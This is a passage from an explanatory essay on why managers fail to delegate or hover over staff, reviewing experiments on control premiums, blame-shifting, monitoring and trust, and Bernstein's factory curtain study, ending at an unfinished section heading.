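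To test the idea more directly, the researchers compared two 25-round games. In the first, a party without the decision right could neither search nor recommend, so a principal who delegated could not be overruled. Principals delegated 67% of the time. In the second, they could be overruled, and they delegated 41% of the time, even though delegating paid more than in the first game. The comparison rests on about 30 principals, and the games differed in more than overruling, since a principal who delegated in the first had nothing left to do. Still, it is hard to see why people who cared only about their earnings would delegate less in the second game.

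### Regret, risk or power

Fehr and colleagues think being overruled hurts because the principal regrets delegating. Principals searched less after delegating than when they kept control. So a principal who found her favourite card after delegating could be fairly sure that she would have found it, and been able to choose it, if she had kept control. If she expects to feel this regret, she may prefer not to delegate.

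Regret could also explain the strange choices of effort. A subordinate who doesn't search won't find out what they missed. A person with the decision right may search, find nothing and wish they had tried harder, and anyone who expects to feel that regret will try too hard.

To measure fear of regret separately, the researchers offered participants a series of coin tosses in which they could win 6 Swiss francs or lose between 2 and 7. People who fear regret should refuse more tosses. Principals in HIGH and PHIGH were 12% less likely to delegate for each toss they refused. People who refused more tosses were also more likely to make no effort as subordinates, and probably more likely to search too hard when in charge, although that result was borderline.

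However, someone may refuse such a bet because they hate losing money, whether or not they would regret the choice. Fehr and colleagues answer that a dislike of losses can't explain why people in charge searched so hard, because an expensive search that fails leaves them worse off. This is a good argument about effort, but it doesn't show that the coin tosses measure regret. The game also doesn't separate regret from a simpler dislike of having someone ignore your advice, because an overruled principal experiences both.

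Ordinary caution is a poor explanation for keeping control. Principals in charge in PHIGH searched at an average effort of 58, which cost about 8.5 points and left them with about 1.5 for the round if nobody found anything. A principal who delegated and didn't search was almost certain to get at least 10. A cautious person might have kept control and searched very little, but most of these principals didn't do that.

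Some people may still like control for its own sake. Even in the game where nobody could be overruled after delegating, principals kept the decision right a third of the time, and regret over being overruled can't explain those choices. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) set out to measure this preference in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*.

### The price of choosing

Bartling and colleagues asked principals in a similar game to state the minimum effort they would require from an agent before handing over the decision right. At exactly that effort, keeping control and delegating should be equally attractive. The same people later valued the possible payoffs from each option as plain lotteries, with no authority attached. If a principal valued the delegation lottery more, she must have been demanding extra money to give up control. A large majority of participants valued decision rights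 beyond their practical benefit.

Other researchers have studied whether people want to control their own earnings when no authority over another person is involved. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) gave each participant, usually a University of Delaware student, a 15-second preview of each of several logic questions. She estimated the chance that she would get her own questions right and that an anonymous partner would get his right. She then made a series of choices between a bet that paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and one that paid $20 if he did. She could see her earlier estimates on the screen as she chose.

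Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. If they had cared only about making money, they would have done so 56.4% of the time, based on their own estimates. On average, they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to rely on themselves.

This method separates a preference for control from overconfidence, which also makes people rely on themselves. In a 2012 version of the paper, whose figures differ somewhat, Owens and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the excess self-reliance to overconfidence and one-third to a preference for control. The most common amount participants would pay for control was zero. Just over a quarter would pay something, and a few would pay to avoid it. Telling participants more about their partner's ability hardly changed what they would pay for control, so the preference doesn't seem to come from uncertainty about the partner. Participants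 in a separate group, who saw the questions but didn't have to write down any probabilities, bet on themselves more often. People may choose control more often when its cost is less obvious.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, asked whether people would also pay for control when they stood to lose money, since they might prefer to let someone else make a choice that could go badly. The researchers analysed data from 50 people, recruited through University College London, who chose between pairs of shapes. In one block, participants won £10 if they chose the right shape and nothing if they chose the wrong one. In another, they lost £10 if they chose the wrong shape and nothing if they chose the right one. No rule connected the shapes with the results, so everyone was right half the time.

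After 120 rounds of practice, participants could hand each choice to an adviser they knew was a computer algorithm, and they saw its success rate and fee. The offers were set up so that delegating was the better financial choice exactly half the time, but participants delegated only 29% of the time, for gains and losses alike. They failed to delegate in nearly half of the cases where they should have, and delegated in only about 5% of the cases where they shouldn't have. Random carelessness would have produced both mistakes about equally often.

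In the gains block, a participant's own guess was worth £5 on average, but the expected payoff from an adviser had to reach £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as not. Overconfidence explained some of this gap, since participants thought they were right 57% of the time. After adjusting for it, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues estimated the premium on keeping control at £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses.

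These premiums are very large for a choice between two meaningless shapes, and they varied widely from person to person. They also depend on a statistical model to estimate when people who rarely delegated would have switched to delegating. The money participants actually gave up is a more reliable measure and was smaller, about 70p per choice in both blocks.

Participants didn't find out whether each choice in this part of the experiment had been right, so they had little chance to see what they had missed, yet they still kept control. Regret of the kind that Fehr and colleagues describe, which follows from learning that you would have done better in charge, is therefore an unlikely explanation here, though participants may have imagined regretting a bad choice of adviser.

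Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that participants knew they were paying for control, because they estimated fairly accurately how often their decisions about delegating were right. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone can know that a quarter of her decisions are wrong without knowing that nearly all her mistakes come from keeping decisions she should have delegated.

### Some people pay not to choose

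In all these experiments, the researchers subtract whatever they can explain in other ways and treat the rest as a taste for control. Freundt, Herz and Kopp point out in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026) that the rest could also include measurement error or something nobody thought to measure. Their method tries to avoid this subtraction. They first adjusted two lotteries until a participant found them equally attractive, then asked how much she would pay to choose between them herself instead of letting a stranger choose. Someone who doesn't care which lottery she gets has no practical reason to pay anything.

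Among 1,422 people from around the world who took part online, the average price was 5.0% of what the lotteries were worth. A repeat in the laboratory with university students gave much the same result. The average hides a split:

- 54% would pay to choose, on average 14% of the lotteries' value.
- 19% would pay nothing either way.
- 27% would pay to have someone else choose, on average 9%.

So a preference for control is common but far from universal, and on average it is modest once practical reasons for keeping control are removed. Standard questionnaires about how much people want control, or feel they have it, didn't predict who would pay to keep control.

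When the alternative was a coin toss instead of a stranger, the average price fell by half but stayed above zero. With a coin toss, no one else can overrule people or exercise power over them, so they must be paying partly to choose for themselves or to avoid chance. Freundt and colleagues can't separate these two motives. The other half of the price seems to depend on the alternative being a person.

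Experiments in other countries also find this preference, but the reason for it is less clear. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (Ferreira and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in France and Japan designed to separate three motives: independence from others, power over others and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for its own sake, and self-reliance was the only motive with a significant effect. That counts against the idea that people hold on to decisions because they enjoy power, at least in a laboratory. The self-reliance finding is harder to reconcile with the coin-toss result, because someone who wants to rely on herself should mind leaving a decision to a coin about as much as leaving it to a stranger.

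In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann found that how much people value a decision right depends on how much is at stake, how risky the decision is, and whether it concerns gains or losses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found no difference between gains and losses, so the effect of possible losses may depend on the task. In Meemann's experiment, people who valued decision rights more tended to care more about self-determination. When they faced losses, they also tended to care more about keeping others from interfering.

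People can have good reasons to give a decision away. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* describes a model in which delegating can be a loss, because the person gives up control, or a relief, because someone else takes responsibility for the outcome. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) concerns people who are poor at making decisions and give up their freedom to choose, even to coercive leaders, in exchange for economic security. A manager who dreads the blame for a decision might therefore delegate too much. Delegating offers her little relief if she will be blamed whoever decides, as Ruth probably will be by head office.

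### From students to managers

These experiments show that some people keep control at their own expense, which is much harder to establish in an office. Many participants didn't delegate even without the usual excuses. They knew the payoffs, had no reputation to protect and didn't have to train anyone.

Participants in Fehr and colleagues' main game earned about $35 an hour. If the value of control changes with the stakes, as Meemann found, a premium of 5% or 15% in the laboratory is weak evidence of how much a manager would give up to keep control of a budget. Participants also dealt with strangers, whereas Yukl and Fu's managers delegated more to people they had worked with for longer. In the card game, the agent's interests always differed from the principal's, and the agent overruled the principal nearly every time he could, but Ruth can choose an analyst who wants the same things from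 the report as she does.

Managers also have options that the principals in the card game lacked. Ruth can hand over part of a decision, or hand it all over and change the result if she dislikes it, as most of García Pont's willing delegators said they would. This could make managers more willing to delegate than the students were. The same dislike of being overruled could also appear later, when a manager takes the work back. The games also leave out some temptations of real supervision, such as a manager's tendency to overrate work she has supervised.

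Another difference is who bears the loss. A participant who gives up £2.50 to pick a shape is spending her own money, and if she enjoys choosing, she may not have made a mistake. If Ruth keeps the report because she likes deciding which accounts to flag, Daniel doesn't get to learn the job, and her employer pays for her time.

Fehr and colleagues assigned authority at random. They suspect that people who earn it through good performance would be even more reluctant to give it up, because they may think they are more competent than others or value the status. This could apply to the many managers who got their jobs by being good at the work they are now supposed to delegate.

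## What else makes managers hold on or hover?

A manager who was promoted for doing a job well may keep doing it because she is still better at it than anyone on her team. About half of the managers Yukl and Fu studied gave this as a reason for keeping tasks. They may be right about their skill and still be wrong to keep the work if, like Ruth, they could spend the time on something more valuable, such as visiting an unhappy client.

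Explaining a job also takes time, sometimes more than delegating it saves. If Ruth's work were a series of one-off tasks that each needed its own briefing, she could reasonably keep most of them. The evidence for this is mostly testimony, such as the Anthropic engineer's about ten-minute tasks, and arithmetic like Ruth's, though the arithmetic is hard to dispute.

There is less evidence that managers keep tasks because they enjoy them. Few managers in Yukl and Fu's study admitted to this, though the laboratory experiments show that many people will pay to make a choice themselves.

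A manager could act on any of these reasons even if she judges her team accurately. She may also misjudge how much her supervision helps.

### Faith in supervision

In *Faith in Supervision and the Self-Enhancement Bias*, Pfeffer, Cialdini and colleagues (1998) looked for psychological reasons why managers resist delegating. According to Buell (1997), writing for Stanford's business school, the researchers recruited 282 MBA students, supposedly to play either managers or subordinates designing a wristwatch advertisement, but every student played a manager. The students judged identical work but had different beliefs about how much supervision had gone into it and how large their own part had been.

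The researchers found two biases. In the first, which they called *faith in supervision*, even observers who had nothing to do with the advertisement thought it was better if they believed a supervisor had been more involved. In the second, *self-enhancement*, students who felt they had personally shaped the advertisement rated it higher still, and also thought more highly of their own managerial ability and of the subordinate. Pfeffer's explanation is that people like to think well of themselves, so anything they have worked on looks better to them.

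The advertisement was always the same, so supervision couldn't have improved it. But a real manager never sees the work her employee would have done without her. If Ruth sits beside Daniel for most of an hour and likes the report, she may well conclude that the hour was worth it. This would explain how a manager comes to overestimate the benefit of her interventions, as she does in Oktal and Yücel's model.

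The outside observers matter too, because Ruth's own boss is one. If he thinks better of reports he knows she has watched over, she gains by hovering even if she knows how little it adds. The experiment didn't test this, but it would help explain why such managers keep hovering.

People who can't easily judge the quality of work may go by the effort put into it, which is a sensible rule but can mislead them. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Input Bias* describes a study in which participants watched two presentations, one on electronic ink and one on optical switches. The researchers told them that one had taken more than eight and a half hours to prepare and the other 37 minutes. Participants preferred whichever one they thought had taken longer, even when the researchers swapped the times. Work that has had more hours or more checking often is better, so although the wristwatch experiment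 shows that belief in supervision can raise a rating by itself, it doesn't show that supervision usually adds nothing.

Both biases weakened when the researchers called the supervisor a "team leader" and the subordinates "team members." Pfeffer blames the biases partly on a belief in leadership that people learn from their culture. He points out that Stanford had a series of talks called "View From The Top" but none giving the view from the middle or the bottom. The effect of the wording fits this idea, though students may instead have claimed less personal credit because the work was a team's. The students were also only rating an advertisement, and a manager who rates her own contribution more modestly might still do the work herself instead of delegating it.

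Pfeffer also suggested forcing managers to delegate by giving them too many direct reports to supervise closely. This would probably work, since Leana's insurance supervisors delegated more when they were busy. Whether the firm would benefit depends on how many errors the managers had been catching through close supervision.

### The surveillance loop

Close supervision can also affect how much a manager trusts the person she supervises. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1958 experiment by the psychologist Lloyd Strickland, in which participants played a supervisor and evaluated two fictitious subordinates. Both subordinates completed similar tasks, but one was monitored more than the other. Participants placed more trust in the one they had monitored less.

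A likely explanation is that they credited the closely watched subordinate's good work to the watching. A manager can be pleased with what someone does under supervision and still doubt that he would do it alone, so this doesn't contradict the wristwatch experiment, in which managers thought better of a subordinate after more involvement.

If a manager watches an employee more because she trusts him less, she can attribute more of his good results to her watching. A manager can enter this surveillance loop even when she reasons correctly.

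Suppose Ruth supervises two analysts, Daniel and Priya. She thinks each is equally likely to be reliable or to work well only when watched. A reliable analyst gets 90% of reports right whether or not Ruth is there. The other kind also gets 90% right when she is there, but only 50% when she isn't. Daniel and Priya each get ten reports right. Ruth is there for eight of Daniel's and two of Priya's.

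The reports Ruth sat in on shouldn't change her view of either analyst, because reliable and unreliable analysts do equally well under supervision. A good report written alone is 1.8 times as likely to come from a reliable analyst (0.9 divided by 0.5). Daniel has written two good reports alone, so the odds that he is reliable are 1.8², or about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. Priya has written eight, so her odds are about 110 to 1, or 99%. Ruth is therefore right to be surer of Priya, even though the two have identical records.

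If she leaves people alone only when she is at least 80% sure of them, she will stop checking on Priya and keep sitting with Daniel. Her estimate for Daniel will then stay at 76% however many good reports he writes with her there. One more good report written alone would raise it to 85%, but she can't see one unless she leaves him alone, which she thinks is still too risky.

Unlike in the earlier example, Daniel has the job and a perfect record, but Ruth still can't learn whether he needs her. She may have started sitting with him only because his desk is nearer. After a year, though, she could easily conclude from those hours that he needed them, and trust him even less than the evidence warrants.

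Ruth's distrust could also become accurate by making Daniel try less hard. *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which two workers had unequal responsibility for a manager's earnings. Either the manager or a random device chose which worker got less. The choice didn't affect the workers' wages, but those with less responsibility put in less effort when the manager had chosen than when the device had. Learning that the manager trusted them more had a smaller and less robust positive effect on effort. If Daniel notices that Ruth checks only his work, he may care less about it and make the mistakes she was looking for.

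However, supervisors can also give monitoring too little credit. Schweitzer and colleagues found people making this mistake when they played repeated rounds of a trust game with the same partner. In the first of four studies, which had 182 participants, one player started each round with five points and could pass some to the other. The experimenters quadrupled whatever the first player passed, and the second player decided how much to return. For example, if the first player passed two points and got four back, the first player ended the round with seven points and the second with four. Unless a round was monitored, the first player didn't learn what the second had done.

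When the second players knew in advance which rounds the first player would monitor, they cooperated in those rounds and exploited their partners in the other rounds. The first players didn't anticipate this. They took good behaviour under monitoring as a sign that a partner was trustworthy, and they trusted that partner too much when they couldn't monitor.

The findings may differ because Strickland's participants could compare two subordinates. The subordinates' results were similar, so the difference in monitoring was easy to notice. Players in the trust game each had only one partner and saw a series of friendly results. If so, a manager with a team might fall into the surveillance loop, while a manager with a single assistant might delegate too much. None of these experiments tested that comparison.

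In both cases, the supervisor is judging someone by behaviour that the supervision may have caused. If Ruth can accept an occasional bad report, she could avoid much of this problem by letting Daniel finish some reports alone and checking a few without telling him which. He couldn't then save his best work for the ones she reads, so a good report would be evidence of how he works without her.

### Passing the buck

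Ruth also has to answer to head office for Daniel's mistakes. This ordinary reason to keep the report can be a good one for her, even if the company would gain from delegation. If head office blames her for every bad report but credits Daniel for the good ones, she bears the risk of delegating while others get much of the benefit.

Yet responsibility can also make people eager to hand a decision over. *With great power, comes great responsibility* (Steffel, 2016) describes experiments that Steffel ran with Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham. In the seven experiments reported in their Irish Times article, *Research gives insight into why delegation occurs*, participants had to choose meals, hotels, investments or tasks. They were two to three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice if it affected someone else as they were if it affected only themselves.

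In one experiment, described in Northeastern University's *New research explains why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants imagined booking a hotel for a business trip and could leave the choice to an office manager. They delegated more often when the room was for their boss than when it was for themselves, especially when the options were poor two-star hotels rather than luxurious five-star ones. In another experiment, participants delegated less when the boss wouldn't find out who had chosen, so they were partly avoiding blame. But they still delegated more than when booking for themselves, which suggests that they also disliked feeling responsible for someone else's bad night.

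When the options were unappealing, participants would hand the choice to a coworker with no relevant expertise, so they weren't delegating to get a better decision. Steffel and Williams, in *Delegating Decisions*, report a similar pattern among consumers, who gave up difficult choices because they expected to regret choosing badly. Fehr and colleagues' principals seem to have kept control because they expected to regret delegating, so expected regret can encourage or discourage delegation, depending on which action a person expects to regret.

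Participants were also less likely to delegate if they would still be officially responsible for the outcome. They avoided delegating to people below them even when the other person would officially be responsible, because they thought they themselves would still be blamed. Steffel suggests this is why managers sometimes keep decisions even when doing so makes the organisation less efficient.

So people tend to hand over a decision that could hurt others if someone of equal or higher status can take responsibility for it, and to keep it if they can only pass it down. Ruth might ask the head of personnel to choose which of her staff to lay off, even though she knows their work better, but refuse to let Daniel choose which accounts to flag, even though he knows them better. She would be delegating too much in the first case and too little in the second, both times to avoid blame.

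### Does the blame move?

Her strategy makes sense only if other people blame whoever made the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured this in *Shifting the Blame*, using a game played for money. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave one player, A, 20 points to divide. A could choose a fair division, with 5 points for everyone, or an unfair one, with 9 each for A and a second player, B, and 1 each for the other two. A could also delegate the choice to B, who couldn't refuse it. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

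If A chose the unfair division, A lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If A delegated and B chose the unfair division, A lost only 1.31 points, while B lost 3.96. B chose the unfair division 40% of the time. A therefore earned an average of 5.93 points by delegating, compared with 4.80 by choosing the fair division and 4.73 by choosing the unfair one.

Players responded to this incentive. The share of A players who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish them and 56% when someone could. Each percentage comes from only about 35 people, but the gap is large. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. The pattern of punishment stayed the same, so the players who lost out didn't learn to recognize delegation as a way to avoid punishment.

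With punishment available, the division was unfair in about 39% of groups when A could delegate and 38% when A couldn't. Delegation shifted the blame but didn't noticeably change how fair the outcomes were.

The person who delegates keeps some of the blame if there is no one else to take it. When A could delegate only to a computerised die that chose the unfair division 40% of the time, A lost 2.98 points after an unfair result. That was less than the 4.64 points A lost for choosing the unfair division directly, but more than twice what A lost after delegating to a person.

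*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* used written scenarios about legislators who delegate to government agencies. Participants blamed legislators significantly less when they delegated, even if the agency was powerless to change the outcome.

When Steffel's participants refused to delegate to subordinates, they may therefore have expected observers to be less forgiving than they really are. But Bartling and Fischbacher's B players weren't subordinates, and a legislature doesn't train or supervise an agency's staff as a manager does her own. Steffel gives the example of John Stumpf, who resigned as chief executive of Wells Fargo after widespread anger that he hadn't known about the bank's fraudulent sales practices or done more to stop them. Ruth could be right to fear that she will take the blame for Daniel's mistakes.

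### Handing someone a burden

People may not be grateful when a decision is delegated to them. Blunden and Steffel (2023), in *The downside of decision delegation*, compared delegating a decision with consulting someone about it. Their studies had 2,478 participants in the United States, according to a summary published by the American Association for Physician Leadership. In one study, 173 online workers chatted with a teammate who asked them either to advise on a decision or to make it. They could then keep the same teammate for the next task or switch. Of those who had to make the decision, 43% switched, compared with 28% of those who gave advice, according to an early presentation of the research, Blunden and Steffel's *The Downside of Delegation* (2019).

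Participants seemed to think that the teammate was dodging a responsibility. Blunden and Steffel found three situations in which the resentment weakened or disappeared:

- The decision was a pleasant one. Delegating a choice about layoffs made people less willing to help with future decisions, but delegating one about bonuses didn't.
- The decision belonged to the person's job. Participants who imagined working at a bank thought it was fairer for their manager to let them choose the site of a new branch if they were responsible for property than if they handled employee benefits.
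- The decision mainly affected the person making it. Participants didn't mind choosing their own schedule for working from home.

People most want to delegate under almost the opposite conditions. They are tempted to hand over decisions that will hurt others, but those decisions are unpleasant to receive. Daniel would probably be happy to choose the report's layout, but he might reasonably object if Ruth asked him to decide which colleague should lose an account.

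Resentment can also damage the work. Biddle (2021), in *Why some employees resist delegation from their managers*, reports a survey by Kalan Norris and colleagues of nearly 150 employees at a mental health care organisation. Employees who saw delegation as an absence of leadership tended to resist passively. James Lemoine, one of the researchers, says they may make a half-hearted effort, or pretend they forgot or misunderstood the request. Men were more likely than women to suspect shirking, but only among employees who doubted their manager's competence. This was one survey in one organisation, so it can't show whether delegation caused the resistance or whether employees who already resented a manager viewed any delegation from that manager negatively.

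Most people don't seem to foresee this when they delegate. In another of Blunden and Steffel's studies, some participants imagined that a colleague had asked for their help in choosing a hotel, and rated the colleague's moral character on a seven-point scale. On average, they gave 5.47 to a colleague who asked for advice and 4.91 to one who delegated the choice. Others imagined making the request and predicted how the helper would rate them. Their predictions averaged 5.22 for asking for advice and 5.01 for delegating, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Fear of resentment is therefore unlikely to explain much of managers' general reluctance to delegate, but it may explain more of women's reluctance.

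### Guilt and backlash

In 2018, Modupe Akinola, Ashley Martin and Katherine Phillips published five studies of men and women who delegate. According to a summary by the Institute for Gender and the Economy, they argue that delegation can develop a subordinate's skills, but that women tend to see it mainly as an assertive act, and other people expect women to be considerate and not bossy. The women in the studies felt guiltier than the men about overburdening subordinates and were more afraid of a backlash.

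The researchers asked managers how often they delegated and also ran a role-playing exercise. *Enabling Productive Thinking to Develop Gender Balance* (Kinias, 2019) reports that participants in managerial roles could delegate a series of tasks or add them to an already crowded agenda. Men delegated more often. Women who delegated spent an average of 33 seconds with the subordinate, compared with 54 seconds for men, and subordinates rated the women as less considerate and supportive. If the women hurried because they felt guilty about asking, their guilt may have contributed to the cold impression they were trying to avoid.

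It is less clear that these women delegated too little. Participants who delegated performed better than those who didn't, which suggests that keeping the tasks was a mistake by the first benchmark, the manager's own payoff. But participants chose whether to delegate, and the more capable ones may have been more willing to. Fear of a backlash may also be rational, given how Blunden and Steffel's participants treated people who delegated to them.

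Akinola and her colleagues also tried to change how people felt about delegating. They gave half of a group of MBAs a short message about how delegation helps a subordinate's career. Women who read it reported less guilt and less negative emotion than men did, or than people who hadn't read it. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they delegated more. The message also appeals to the expectation that women should be considerate, and Akinola has said she would like to see other approaches, such as telling women that delegating helps them get more done.

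## What does close supervision do to the people supervised?

Ruth's hovering could make Daniel work worse or hide how he works. The break-even calculation for her report left out these possibilities and assumed that hovering either prevented his mistakes or made no difference to them. Economists have studied a very simple version of this problem, in which a principal can require a minimum amount of work.

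### The price of a minimum

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) gave each agent 120 points and each principal none. The agent chose how many points to give up, and the principal received double that number. Giving up points stood in for effort, which benefits an employer more than it burdens the worker.

Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could impose a minimum or leave the agent free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the treatment, and imposing it cost nothing. Agents stated what they would give with and without the minimum before they knew which the principal had chosen.

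If agents cared only about money, they would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so every principal should impose it. The results were different:

| Minimum available | Average given when imposed | Average given when free | Principal's average earnings, imposed / free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 24.4 / 50.2 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 35.0 / 46.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 50.8 / 53.4 |

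When a principal imposed the lowest minimum, their expected earnings fell by about half. The highest minimum reduced earnings only a little, because the least generous agents had to give much more, which nearly made up for what the others held back.

Suppose that without a minimum, four agents in ten would give nothing and the other six would give 40 points each, for an average of 24. With a minimum of 10, the four give 10 points each. If the other six don't mind the minimum and still give 40, the average rises to 28, but if they cut their gifts to 20, it falls to 16. The principal breaks even if each of the six gives about 6.7 points less.

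Most agents who cut back said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Agents gave more when the experimenters set a minimum of 10 than when a principal chose the same minimum. Abraham and Krcal's workers drew a similar distinction between a manager's choice and a random one.

Most principals chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10, so they may have seen the danger of doing so. They also had less to give up than the principals in Fehr and colleagues' card game, since the agent decided how much to give with or without a minimum.

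Setting a minimum isn't quite close supervision, because nobody watches the agent or interferes with how he works. The nearest equivalent in Ruth's office would be a rule that Daniel must flag at least five accounts a week, and he might then flag exactly five.

### Weaker effects in the replications

In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the treatments with the two lower minimums four times, using 476 students from different subject pools. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine the benefit of forcing the least generous agents to give something.

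The difference could come partly from who took part, since the samples varied in their demographics. In the example above, if seven in ten agents gave nothing without a minimum, the average would be 12. A minimum of 10 would raise it to 13, even if the other three cut their gifts from 40 to 20. Each generous agent would react as strongly as before, but there would be too few of them to outweigh the gain from the others. The replications don't settle why the original losses were so much larger.

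Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave participants the original study's questionnaire, which asked how motivated they would be in imaginary work situations. The answers resembled the original ones, so their participants described much the same dislike of control as the original participants had, but acted on it less.

The researchers had another 228 people play the game for a flat fee, so that giving points away no longer cost anyone money. This time the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. A likely reason is that people are more generous with points that aren't worth money, so they have more to withdraw when someone annoys them.

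Surveys that ask employees how they would respond to a micromanager may therefore overstate how much work people would hold back. But many employees earn a fixed salary and put in extra effort without being paid for it, so it isn't obvious which version of the game is closer to office work.

The economist Bruno Frey suggested in the 1990s that monitoring does the most damage when the manager and worker have a personal relationship, because that is when distrust hurts. If he was right, tighter control of remote staff should be less likely to backfire than Ruth sitting down beside Daniel.

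### Behind the curtain

In these games an agent can respond to control only by giving less. A real worker can also put on a show for the supervisor. Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found this happening at what was then the world's second-largest mobile phone factory, in southern China. Managers had designed the factory so they could see everything. The floors were open for the length of several football fields, and hat colours showed each worker's job and rank.

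Bernstein placed three Chinese-born students on the assembly lines as ordinary recruits. Only three senior people at the plant knew who the students were. Early on, their new colleagues taught them tricks for working faster, and then taught them to stop using the tricks when a manager came into view.

One job was to put bar code stickers on covers and fit the covers to circuit boards. The official method was to apply the stickers one at a time and later take each board out again to scan it. Workers preferred to scan the stickers while still on the roll, put them on a whole tray of covers and then fit the covers to the boards. One of the students thought this made applying the stickers at least four times faster. Her trainer went back to the official method when a supervisor was hovering, unless the line was busy.

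Other workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves because this made small parts easier to handle. When a customer visited, they warned each other and everyone put on intact gloves. Some lines also used more workers than the rules allowed, and sent the extra ones to a rest area when somebody important came by. The open floor and the coloured hats helped workers hide these practices, because they could see managers coming from far away.

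The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they weren't hiding the tricks for money. They told the students that managers didn't understand the work, and that getting a better method accepted took more time and trouble than hiding it. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and one veteran said that managers wanted every suggestion backed by data, which workers on the line didn't have.

So managers who walked the floor saw slower work than usual and learned little about how the lines ran when they weren't there. Even the hourly figures on the whiteboards were unreliable. One worker wrote down 240 units every hour without checking the computer, because managers would come over to complain if the figure was below target. The line still met its target by the end of the day.

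Ten months later Bernstein returned to run an experiment, planning to make the lines more visible. While engineers were hanging a curtain between two lines, a worker said they could be much more productive with curtains all the way round, so he tested her idea instead. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night crew, worked behind curtains for five months, while 14 similar lines stayed in the open.

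| | Defect-free units per hour, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with curtains | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

The curtains raised output by about 25 units an hour, or 11.5%, after allowing for the slight fall on the other lines. Bernstein describes the gain as up to 10–15%. The estimate was smaller, at around 15 to 17 units, or 7–8%, when he compared each line with its own past output. His strictest test, which reduced each crew's record to one average before the curtains and one after, gave a gain of 21 units. But only four crews worked behind curtains, so the data are consistent with a gain of anything from about 2 to 40 units.

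People sometimes work harder because they know they are in a study. The night shift provides some evidence against that explanation, because output there rose from 212 units an hour to 247 even though workers thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. But crews swapped between days and nights every month or so, and workers may have stopped believing this over five months of swapping.

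### Why hiding the work helped

The workers said three changes contributed about equally: they could fix temporary problems, try out new methods, and stop wasting effort on interruptions and on hiding what they did.

Before the curtains were hung, workers who departed from the posted instructions to get round a fault risked being blamed for the fault, so it was safer to stop and wait for an expert. One of the students saw managers arrive as soon as a bottleneck formed, but the line then waited two hours for an engineer who could authorise a fix. Behind the curtain, workers moved to wherever they were needed and learned their neighbours' jobs.

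The computers gave error messages in English, which most of the workers couldn't read. On the first day behind the curtain, a line supporter, who assisted the crew, asked the workers to copy down every message they didn't understand. He got an English-speaking engineering manager to help translate the list and posted the answers beside the machine. After that, workers could deal with simple faults, such as a failed software upload, without calling anyone.

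The workers also experimented more. The students counted 16 new ideas in the first week, including some that workers had been waiting for a chance to try. A new method can slow a line down before speeding it up, and a middle manager who saw only the slowdown had little reason to allow the method.

Managers could still see how much each line produced, because computers tracked its output in real time, and they could walk through the curtain whenever they liked. But they could no longer constantly watch how people worked, and the workers gained something close to the authority to choose their own methods. For Ruth, the equivalent would be to stay at her own desk until Daniel has finished his report, and then read it.

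The experiment has limits beyond the small number of lines. It took place in one factory, whose rules may have been unusually bad. Bernstein also couldn't remove the curtains to see whether output fell again, because production was changing over to new products. Some of the hidden shortcuts may have weakened safeguards. Workers said their methods caused no quality or safety problems, but an hourly count of defect-free units would miss faults that appeared after customers bought the devices.

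### People with a reason to cheat

Workers at the phone factory gained little by deceiving managers about their output, since they had to meet the quota anyway. In a field experiment published in 2002, Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues studied employees who had more to gain from deception. These employees worked in call centres, asking the public for donations, and earned more if they reported more successful calls, so they could profit by reporting pledges that nobody had made. The company checked by phoning some of the supposed donors, and the researchers varied how much of the cheating these checks appeared to catch.

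When the checks seemed to catch less cheating, a significant fraction of employees cheated more, but a substantial proportion didn't change their behaviour. Those who thought the company treated them unfairly or didn't care about them were more likely to take advantage.

This is good evidence that monitoring can prevent losses. It also fits the curtain experiment better than it first appears, because the company checked what the calls achieved and left the callers to make them on their own. A manager can mostly stop supervising how people work and still check their results extensively.

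However, monitoring one aspect of people's work can make other aspects worse. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* describes a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. The researchers monitored and penalised mistakes, but didn't monitor punctuality or theft. Monitoring improved the quality of the work only when the penalties were harsh. It made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalties, and had no effect on theft (10% of the students stole).

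An experiment that measured only mistakes would have missed the lateness. Ruth could miss a similar problem if she judged her supervision only by the figures in the report. Daniel might give her fewer wrong numbers but less warning when he hears that a client is unhappy, because she never checks whether he passes on such news.

Frequent assessment does sometimes go with better work. *The Invisible Eye?* found that call quality in call centres was higher when employees were assessed more often. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so supervisors who assessed people more often may also have coached them more. Being seen by colleagues can help too. Bernstein cites a 2009 study by Alexandre Mas and Enrico Moretti, who found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when more productive cashiers could see them. Unlike the factory managers, those colleagues knew exactly how to do the job.

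### The average effect of monitoring

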